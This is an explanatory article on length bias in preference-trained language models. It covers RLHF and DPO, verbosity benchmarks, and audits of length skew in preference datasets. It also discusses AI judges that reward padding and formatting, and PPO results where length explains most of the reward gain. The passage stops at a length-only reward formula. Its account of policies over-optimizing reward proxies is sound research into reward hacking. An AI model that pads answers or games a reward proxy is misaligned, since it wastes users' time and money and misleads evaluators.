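# Length bias in aligned language models and its origin in preference data

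## Preference training and the claim that it rewards length

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then train it further to answer requests usefully. A common method for this second stage is preference training, in which people or other models compare two answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. Models tend to give longer answers after preference training. The extra text is sometimes useful, but often it is padding, which wastes readers' time and costs customers money because companies sell model output by the token.

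A common explanation for length bias is that the preferred answers in the comparison data are longer than the rejected ones, so the model learns to write longer answers. This is plausible, but it combines several claims, and how well they hold depends on how the training works.

### How preference training works

The standard recipe is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. About 40 contractors began by writing example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. This step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability that the model assigns to the examples. Preference training starts from the resulting SFT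 model.

The researchers then sampled several answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ ($w$ for "winner" and $l$ for "loser"). The labels are noisy, since contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The pairs also don't include the contractor's reasons for each choice.

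The developer then uses the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. To connect these scores with the labellers' choices, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

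Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The chance that a labeller prefers one answer depends only on its lead in score. Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

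The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is reversed. Scoring answers on any feature that separates chosen from rejected ones helps lower the loss, whether or not the labellers cared about that feature.

In the last stage the language model itself, now called the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts, and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy $\pi_\theta$ towards answers with higher scores. It works towards this objective:

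$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the SFT model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had earlier applied the recipe to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They wrote that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

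This pipeline is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a route without a separate reward model, known as DPO. They started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term in $Z(x)$. That term is very hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt. It cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, and a difference of rewards is all that the Bradley–Terry model needs. Putting this difference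 into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \quad \text{where} \quad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The quantity $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the implicit reward, which replaces the reward model's score. An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model. DPO raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, giving the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order. It can train on a fixed dataset of pairs, without the policy generating any answers.

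### How verbose recent models are

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) shows how four models answered when asked which planet is the largest in the solar system, a question that needs only a one-word answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo replied "Jupiter". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 also named Jupiter, but added correct information that the question didn't ask for. All three gave the planet's diameter in miles and kilometres, and DeepSeek-V3.2 included a bulleted list with an entry on the Great Red Spot and a closing sentence that named Jupiter again.

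Borisov and colleagues built YapBench, a benchmark of 304 requests for which a short answer is best. Sixty are too vague to act on, such as a lone "42" or "fix this", and call for a brief acknowledgement or a request to clarify. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or one command. For each request, the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is still correct and clear. An answer's YapScore is the number of characters by which it exceeds that minimum, or zero if it does not. For example, the minimum for the freezing point of water in Celsius is "0", so a 147-character reply that mentions atmospheric pressure and impurities scores 146. A model's YapIndex is the average of its median scores in the three groups. The researchers count only the visible answer, without formatting symbols or separately reported reasoning.

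The test covered 76 model configurations, including some models with reasoning mode both on and off. Half had a YapIndex above roughly 270 characters, which is two or three sentences of surplus text. The table gives the YapIndex for a selection of them, in characters.

| Model | YapIndex | Vague input | Single fact | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
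| GLM-4.7 | 66.3 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 226 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 426.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

The least verbose model dates from 2023, and newer models were only slightly more verbose overall. Across the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and YapIndex was 0.21, so date accounts for about 4% of the variation. Of the two GLM models, both from Z.AI, the later one has less than a twentieth of the earlier one's surplus. The estimate for GLM-4.5 is rough (plus or minus 487), but a drop of that size suggests that developers can change verbosity and that it is not a fixed consequence of capability. YapBench is limited because the choice of a minimal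 answer is partly a matter of taste, the researchers did not check whether replies were correct, and short requests reveal little about how a model handles a long task.

Some evidence on long tasks comes from law. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compares models' answers with reference answers by experts, which average 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 words per answer and GPT-5.5 about 990. Only GPT-5.4-mini, at about 350, wrote less than the experts. Models with longer answers tended to be more accurate, but GPT-5.5 had the second-best accuracy with one of the shortest answers. Much of the extra length consisted of section headings, background and point-by-point treatment of undisputed matters.

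The trend since then is unclear. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that mean output length on benchmark questions has grown about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and 5-fold for reasoning models, though longer output on a hard problem need not be padding. There are also signs of a shift toward concision. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes the model as more concise by default and suggests that developers revisit prompts that ask for brevity. *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (The Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) reports an argument by the researchers Clark, Martin and Mahowald that the prose of frontier models has become so dense that readers struggle with it, though dense prose can still be too long.

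### Where the claim came from

Researchers suspected from the beginning that length affected judgments of quality. Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit this effect by keeping only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. Their policies still learned to write longer summaries. They estimated that length differences explained about a third of the gap between their 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model and its supervised counterpart.

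A year later, OpenAI researchers tried to reduce the problem through their instructions to labellers. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) warns that labellers may systematically prefer longer summaries if they value information over concision. The researchers therefore asked labellers to treat each summary's length as its budget and to choose the summary that used its budget better. Length then had an insignificant effect on judged quality. This is encouraging, but the project also capped the length of summaries and had no comparison group working under ordinary instructions, so it is hard to say how much the instruction achieved.

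Ouyang and colleagues suggested something close to this claim when discussing InstructGPT's faults. The model gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. Asked what happens to a pumpkin when a cannonball hits it at high speed, it listed unpredictable factors and possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would most likely explode. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility. The labellers may have rewarded hedging as a result, and the reward model may have learned this preference from them. The researchers did not test this explanation.

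The best-known statement of this claim came with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. In a list of the model's limitations, OpenAI (2022) called it "excessively verbose" and gave two causes. One was a bias in the training data, because the people rating answers favoured long ones that seemed more thorough. The other was over-optimization, which was already a familiar problem. People often omit the second cause. Over-optimization means training a policy so hard for high scores that the scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. OpenAI therefore blamed both the data and the training process, but the post has no measurements for either. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which belongs to the same GPT-3.5 line as the model OpenAI described, ranked first for brevity in YapBench.

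In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the longer answers that most researchers had for a while treated as a side effect of PPO. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO, its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 on open-ended questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions and from 59 to 94 in dialogue. They found that length accounted for much of the gain in reward and pointed to reward models, and the preference data behind them, as the main source of the length bias.

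### The chain from labels to longer answers

The claim conflates length skew, length bias and verbosity. A dataset has length skew when the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one more often than the reverse. A labeller, judge or reward model has length bias when it favours the longer answer more than its added content merits. A model's answers are verbose when they are longer than the request needs. Each can occur without the others. For example, a fair labeller will produce length skew if the longer answers in a dataset are better, while a labeller with a strong length bias will produce none if the two answers in every pair have the same length.

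The claim has four steps. First, some mixture of labellers' tastes and the way developers generate and pair the answers creates a length skew in the preference pairs. Second, a reward model, or the implicit reward in DPO, fits that skew and acquires a length bias. Third, because longer answers score higher, training makes the policy produce more of them. Finally, a judge compares the new policy with the old one, and if the judge also has a length bias, it prefers the longer answers and the added verbosity is mistaken for improvement.

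The judge used to evaluate a model may also favour length. In the InstructGPT project, the contractors who labelled the training data also carried out the main evaluations, so any preference they had for longer answers would have affected both. Researchers now often use a language model as the judge. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that the win rates GPT-4 gave to a set of 13-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in their answers. This correlation does not prove bias, because better models may also give more detailed answers.

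Park and colleagues also raised a difficulty for the claim, which is how a small length difference in the preference data could have such a large effect on the trained model. In the dialogue and summary data they examined, chosen answers were on average only a few tokens longer than rejected ones, yet their DPO policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

The formulas may partly explain how preference training makes answers longer. Suppose that the longer answer is chosen in 60% of pairs and that nothing else predicts the choice. The reward model then minimises its loss by scoring the longer answer higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Under the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, the odds of the longer answer against the shorter one grow by a factor of $1.5^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.25 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 58 at $\beta = 0.1$. These numbers are only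 illustrative, because real training does not reach the exact solution and real answers differ in much besides length. However, Park and colleagues also found that policies wrote longer answers at lower values of $\beta$. On this account, the preference data determine the direction of the change, and the training settings strongly affect its size.

Attributing a model's verbosity to its preference data means claiming that a second model, trained with the same base model, SFT stage, algorithm and settings but different preference pairs, would answer at a different length. Observing that the chosen answers were longer and that the policy's answers grew does not establish this. The policy might also have grown wordier on pairs balanced for length, because of the loss function, tendencies of the base model or later training on other rewards.

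Retraining on altered pairs is the most direct test, but it is hard to change the pairs without changing anything else. Removing pairs in which the longer answer won leaves less data and removes whatever else the model would have learned from them. How the pairs should be changed also depends on why they favour length. If labellers prefer longer answers, new instructions or new labellers could remove the skew. If the chosen answers came from a stronger and wordier model than the rejected ones, new instructions might change very little, and the developer would have to generate the answers differently.

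## How long the preferred answers are in preference datasets, and why

Length skew in preference data is the first step toward length bias in the model, and the easiest to check. Researchers count how often the chosen answer in a preference pair is longer than the rejected one. This gives the length-heuristic accuracy, which is how often the rule "the longer answer is the chosen one" gives the right label. A value of 50% means no skew. Some audits instead compare the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers. The two measures can differ because a few very long answers can shift an average while barely affecting the count.

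Most public datasets have a length skew. It is usually modest when people or AI judges pick the better answer, but it can be very large when the developer decides in advance which model's answers to mark as chosen.

### What the audits found

Singhal and colleagues calculated length-heuristic accuracy for three datasets labelled in different ways. WebGPT comes from an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser, and human labellers compared its long-form answers. Stack contains pairs of answers to technical questions on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as chosen. RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrast distillation) has no labeller. A language model writes both replies in a dialogue, but the developers add an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" to the prompt for one reply and mark that reply as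 rejected.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Pairs used | Mean answer length (tokens) | Length-heuristic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human labellers | 19,600 | 169 | 55.7% |
| Stack | Upvotes | 100,000 | 236 | 59.6% |
| RLCD | Instructions in the prompt | 40,000 | 45 | 63.1% |

The longer answer is preferred in about 557 of every 1,000 WebGPT pairs. If nothing else predicted the label, a reward model would fit this by scoring the longer answer about 0.23 higher, compared with 0.39 for Stack and 0.54 for RLCD. RLCD has the largest skew of the three, but nobody labelled its pairs, so labellers' preference for long answers can't be the cause there. The cause may be that a model prompted to be unhelpful writes less.

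In two other widely used datasets, chosen responses are slightly longer on average than rejected ones. Anthropic's helpful-harmless data consists of conversations with an AI assistant, in which people compared two replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. Reddit TL;DR is the set of summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used. Park and colleagues found that chosen replies in the helpful-harmless data averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The medians were also higher for chosen responses, by six tokens in the helpful-harmless data and two in TL;DR.

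The average gaps are about 5% and 8%. In the dialogue data, the lengths of chosen replies have a standard deviation of 74 tokens, so the gap is about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Summaries vary much less in length, and the TL;DR gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Length therefore probably predicts the label better in TL;DR than in the dialogue data, even though the TL;DR gap is smaller in tokens.

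In a more recent audit of the helpful-harmless data, *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found that chosen replies were on average 2.87 words, or 16 characters, longer than rejected ones. A token is roughly three quarters of a word, so this is almost the same gap that Park and colleagues measured. In most pairs the two replies had nearly the same length, and large differences were rare.

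Oprea and Bâra also tested how much length helps to predict the label. They trained reward models on the text of the replies and then gave them extra inputs. For the best model, adding length raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 72% to 75%, adding a toxicity score raised it to 78%, and adding a measure of similarity between prompt and reply raised it to 77%. A model that reads the text already has some information about its length, so the gain from adding length doesn't cleanly measure what length contributes. Still, length appears to be one of several clues in this dataset, and a fairly weak one.

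Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) conducted the widest audit, which covers 14 preference datasets popular on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, they found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones and took this as a sign of length bias in human labelling.

The second half of that conclusion is doubtful, because many of these datasets don't use human labels. One pairs answers by human experts with answers by ChatGPT. Another gets its labels from a reward model. The dataset that the audit calls AnthropicHH is a modified version of the helpful-harmless data in which GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers, so the length of those answers reflects how GPT-4 tends to write more than anyone's preferences. The datasets also overlap, since two are versions of UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-rated answers,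 and several are mixtures of existing datasets. The audit is good evidence that length skew is widespread, but it can't separate the possible causes.

The largest recent count of human preferences alone is in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, October 2026), which examined 155,577 votes by users of Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. The users preferred the shorter answer 40.3% of the time by character count and 40.1% by word count. The totals include pairs of equal length, so the longer answer won at most 59.7% of the votes by character count, which is close to the figure for Stack. Arena's users ask their own questions and don't follow annotation guidelines, so a skew of this size can arise without paid labellers or their instructions.

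Medical answers show a similar pattern. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) examined pairwise preferences between answers to clinical vignettes, which are short descriptions of patients' cases, and found that winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones. The researchers also scored the answers against a separate rubric, and preference was negatively associated with scores on its safety-critical parts. This makes it harder to argue that the longer answers won because they were safer.

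### Human labellers and voters

A common explanation for the skew is that labellers tend to prefer more detailed answers. Hu and colleagues believe this but did not measure it in the 14 datasets, though a separate experiment they ran lends it some support. They had GPT-4 answer 805 requests twice, once when told to be concise and once when told to be detailed. Then 25 researchers and technology professionals compared these answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones, which averaged about 364 words. The detailed answers won 61.6% of their comparisons and the concise ones won 10.8%.

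Asking for more detail gained about 12 points over an even split, while asking for concision lost about 39. Readers seem to have minded missing content much more than they valued extra content. But the instructions changed the answers' content as well as their length, so the experiment can't show that people favour length for its own sake.

Another approach is to ask labellers for their reasons. The annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference, a large human-labelled dataset, wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that about 31% of these justifications contained at least one word about length, such as "concise", "detailed" or "thorough". The figure was 46.5% for the earlier HelpSteer2 data, whose justifications were more than twice as long and so had more room for such words.

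Labellers clearly notice length, or at least level of detail. However, the search counts "too long" and "nicely detailed" in the same category, so it doesn't show whether length made labellers more or less likely to prefer an answer. Words such as "comprehensive" may also describe an answer's content rather than its length.

Labellers often disagree about length, too. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people labelled each pair. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. After excluding cases where nobody had more than a slight preference, the researchers found that labellers disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

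They then read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. Verbosity was the most common of ten causes in both samples, playing a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. These percentages overlap with those for other causes because a disagreement can have more than one. For example, one user asked whether gold or silver makes a better necklace for a gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it mostly depends on the person's taste. The researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes.

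These disagreements matter for length skew because developers commonly keep only the majority's choice. If each annotator independently prefers the longer answer 60% of the time, a majority of three will prefer it about 65% of the time, and a majority of five about 68%. Real annotators are not independent, but the example shows how majority voting can strengthen a mild tendency while removing the votes for shorter answers from the data. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models scored disputed pairs about as decisively as pairs on which annotators agreed, even when the models were trained on every annotator's label.

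A less charitable explanation is that labellers pick the longer answer without reading it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked what participants read as they chose between two answers, though it reports no figures on length skew. Participants moved a mouse over the words to reveal them. They earned $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, so they had little incentive to take their time, yet they read less than 10% of the words in only 1.9% of trials. Knowing that the software tracked their reading may have made them more careful. The researchers also point out that it can be sensible to stop reading an excessively verbose answer early, so partial reading doesn't always favour the longer answer.

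Annotation instructions could strengthen or weaken all of these tendencies. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness, which left each person to decide whether extra length helps. OpenAI's labellers for book summaries were told to treat length as a budget. None of the audits above compares labels for the same answers under different instructions, so the size of this effect is unknown. That comparison would be fairly cheap and would show how much of the skew a developer could remove just by rewording the guidelines.

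Upvotes raise a different problem because people who vote on a website aren't asked to compare two answers and may have read only one. Votes can depend on when someone posted an answer and how many people saw it, as well as on its quality. A longer technical answer may also deserve its votes, because it has room for working code or an explanation of why the code works. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding length can be legitimate when it brings more information. They report the skew in the Stack data but don't test what caused it.

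### AI judges as labellers

Because human labels are expensive, developers often ask a language model to compare the answers. Early model judges had a stronger length bias than people did. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) describes a test of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on pairs from the helpful-harmless data, where human labellers already tended to prefer longer replies. The models usually agreed with the human labeller when the human had chosen the longer reply, but they often picked the longer reply even when the human had chosen the shorter one. On the paper's measure of verbosity bias, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

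Later judges differ from one another. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. The expanded answers were about 2.8 times as long but added no new facts, so a fair judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one, and it runs from −1 (always the shorter) to +1 (always the longer). A second test compared plain prose with the same content formatted in Markdown, with headings, bold text and bullet points. A positive score on this test means that the judge favoured the formatted version.

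| Judge | Bias towards longer answers | Bias towards formatted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured length, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured brevity. Claude's score reflects a net difference of only six verdicts across 50 pairs, so this finding is tentative. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the expansions, and judges might respond differently to padding written by people or other models.

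Soumik also tested whether the judges could recognise useful length. In 25 further pairs, one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. All five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of these pairs. The judges with a length bias could therefore tell when an answer was incomplete, but they also rewarded filler.

Two developers could therefore send the same answers to different judges and get datasets with different amounts of length skew. Formatted answers are also often longer, because writers use headings and lists to organise more material. A judge that doesn't favour length itself, such as Claude Sonnet 4, might still produce a length skew by favouring formatting.

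### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

Some developers have a stronger model and a weaker model each answer every prompt, and they always mark the stronger model's answer as chosen, without using a judge. This approach rests on the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if neither is especially good. Olmo 3's developers used such pairs alongside judged ones to train their open language model.

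The risk is that the dataset will record every consistent difference between the two models, including differences unrelated to quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) calculated the strength of this effect in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. For any yes-or-no feature of an answer, such as having more than 300 words, let $p_c$ be the share of the stronger model's answers with the feature and $p_r$ the share of the weaker model's. A simple rule based on this feature is to choose the answer that has it, and toss a coin if both or neither do.

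The rule is right without a coin toss when only the stronger model's answer has the feature, which happens with probability $p_c(1-p_r)$ if the two models write independently. A coin toss is necessary with probability $p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)$, and it is right half the time. Adding the first probability to half of the second gives $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$. If the weaker model has the feature more often, the opposite rule works equally well, so the general formula for the accuracy is:

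$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

For example, if the stronger model writes more than 300 words 70% of the time and the weaker one 20% of the time, the rule identifies the chosen answer in 75% of pairs. Collecting more pairs doesn't lower that figure, because the two models still write long answers at the same rates.

To measure the skew in practice, Curci and colleagues started with the preference dataset for a small OLMo 2 model. Several models had written the original answers, and an AI judge had ranked them. The researchers kept the prompts but replaced the answers with new ones from a single pair of models, always marking the larger model's answer as chosen.

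| Source of the chosen answer | Source of the rejected answer | Chosen answer is longer | Median difference (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models, ranked by a judge | Several models, ranked by a judge | 55.3% | 64 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81.7% | 510 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81.5% | 524 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 1B | 43.8% | −8 |

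The prompts were the same throughout, so the differences in skew must come from how the researchers generated and ranked the answers. A skew of 82% is far larger than any in the human-labelled data above. In the earlier simplified calculation, it corresponds to a score advantage of about 1.5 for the longer answer, more than six times the figure for WebGPT.

The size difference between the two models explains little of this skew. Replacing Qwen3-4B with a model eight times as large left the skew unchanged. The Gemma models are much closer in size than the Qwen3 models, yet they had the largest skew. The larger OLMo 2 models wrote answers about as long as the smallest model's, or slightly shorter. The skew seems to depend on whether the larger model in a particular family happens to be wordier, which a developer can check by generating a few hundred answers before building the dataset.

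Using more models reduces the problem, because the wordier model of a pair then sometimes writes the rejected answer. If a judge picks answers purely on quality, and quality is unrelated to length, the skew averages out to zero. But if better models also tend to write more, some skew will remain however many models are used. This may be one reason the original OLMo 2 set still has a skew of 55%, although a length bias in its judge would have the same effect.

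Filtering pairs after labelling can also change the length skew, and even reverse it. Driss and colleagues scored the Arena votes with three methods that estimate how much each pair helps a reward model judge answers in science, mathematics and coding, then kept only the highest-scoring pairs. In the top 10% by one method, TracIn, voters had preferred the shorter answer in 80.6% of pairs, compared with 40.3% in the full data. The other two methods gave 57.2% and 45.3%, and a random tenth of the data gave 39.9%. The effect nearly vanished when the researchers kept 90% of the pairs. So a developer who filters heavily for useful examples may greatly change the length skew without having considered length.

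### What an audit cannot show

Driss and colleagues caution that their count does not show that length caused the preferences, and the same is true of every audit above. A longer answer may win because it covers more of the question, in which case the skew reflects good judgment.

Hu and colleagues found some evidence for this when they had GPT-4 judge altered answers against its ordinary ones. Answers that repeated the same text three times lost more often than they won, and so did answers padded with broad, unrelated details. When the researchers asked for answers of different lengths, the win rate (the share of comparisons that an answer wins) rose from 21% at an average of 146 words to 71% at 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913 words. GPT-4 evidently didn't just choose the longer answer. But three judges in Soumik's test rewarded filler, so content isn't the whole explanation either, and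 we can't tell from answer lengths alone how much content and length each contribute.

An overall figure can also hide opposite skews within a dataset. If the longer answer wins 70% of the time on mathematics problems and 30% of the time on coding problems, a dataset with equal numbers of both will have a length-heuristic accuracy of 50%. A reward model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt, so it could still learn to favour longer answers in mathematics and shorter ones in coding. Most of the audits report a single number for each dataset and would miss this.

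Length may also be a proxy for another feature. Curci and colleagues looked at the formatting of answers to school-level mathematics problems from one of the OLMo 2 model pairs, which had almost no length skew. Given one chosen and one rejected answer, a simple classifier that used only features such as bold text and hash marks would still rank them correctly about 83% of the time. For another pair of models, the figure was 100%. A dataset without length skew can therefore still teach a model to favour superficial features. Where there is a skew, the reward model may be picking up on formatting, with length as a side effect.

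The size of the skew in a preference dataset is a poor guide to how much longer a model's answers will become. In the experiments by Singhal and colleagues, WebGPT had the smallest skew of the three datasets, but it was the only one with which answers more than doubled in length. If a reward model simply copied the skew in its data and the policy followed in proportion, answers would have grown least with WebGPT. They grew by the smallest proportion with Stack, partly because those answers were already close to the maximum length before preference training. The prompts and starting models also differed, and three datasets are too few to establish a trend.

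## How much of the reward gain disappears when length is held fixed

After PPO on WebGPT, answers were more than twice as long, and the reward model scored them much higher. The policy might have learned to write better answers that happened to be longer, or the extra length might have raised the scores by itself. To separate these possibilities, Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training.

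The researchers started from public SFT versions of Llama-7B, a small language model that Meta released in early 2023. They trained a separate reward model on each of three datasets, WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, and ran PPO for 150 to 200 steps. The SFT model and the trained policy each answered 500 held-out prompts in at most 256 tokens. The researchers scored these answers with the same reward model that had guided PPO, so the analysis concerns what raises the reward, which may differ from what helps a reader.

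### Comparing answers of similar length

The researchers sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they subtracted the average reward of the SFT model's answers from that of the policy's answers. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. The result is the non-length reward gain (NRG):

$$\mathrm{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b^{\mathrm{SFT}} + n_b^{\mathrm{PPO}}}{N}\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

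Here $n_b$ is the number of a model's answers in bucket $b$, $\bar r_b$ is their average reward, and $N$ is the total number of answers from both models. Demographers use a similar method to compare death rates in two countries when one has an older population.

Suppose answers fall into two length buckets, short and long, and each model writes 100 answers. The SFT model writes 80 short answers with an average reward of 0 and 20 long ones with an average of 1, so its overall average is 0.2. After PPO, the policy writes 20 short answers averaging 0.1 and 80 long ones averaging 1.1, for an overall average of 0.9. The total gain is 0.7, but the average within each bucket rose by only 0.1, so the non-length reward gain is 0.1, or 14% of the total. The other 0.6 comes from moving 60 of the 100 answers into the long bucket, where rewards are one point higher.

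The table shows the results for the real data. The last column is for a second set of policies, trained with a KL penalty three times as strong.

| Dataset | Total reward gain | Non-length reward gain | Non-length share | Non-length share, stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |

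By this measure, longer answers account for almost all of the reward gain on WebGPT, nearly three quarters on RLCD and a little under half on Stack.

Stack may differ because its answers were already close to the 256-token limit before PPO. Singhal and colleagues also suggest that technical questions may depend more on features other than length. If the limit is responsible, a higher limit would have produced longer answers and perhaps a lower non-length share. The researchers did find that Stack policies tended to write answers of unbounded length after PPO.

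The 2% figure for WebGPT is imprecise because the policy's answers were so much longer than the SFT model's that few buckets contained many answers from both. The researchers therefore also trained policies with the stronger KL penalty, which kept WebGPT answers to an average of 120 tokens. The non-length share was then 15%, mainly because the total gain had shrunk from 0.82 to 0.20. The non-length gain was 0.03, almost the same as before.

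Gains this small are also sensitive to the width of the length buckets. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 while answers grew by 130 tokens, or about 0.006 per token. If the policy's answers were just three tokens longer than the SFT model's in the same bucket, that could explain the whole non-length gain of 0.02. The safest reading is that PPO on WebGPT raised the reward almost entirely by making answers longer.

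### Rewarding length alone

If length explains most of the reward gain, a reward based only on length should work about as well as a trained reward model. Singhal and colleagues tested this by running PPO with the following reward:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

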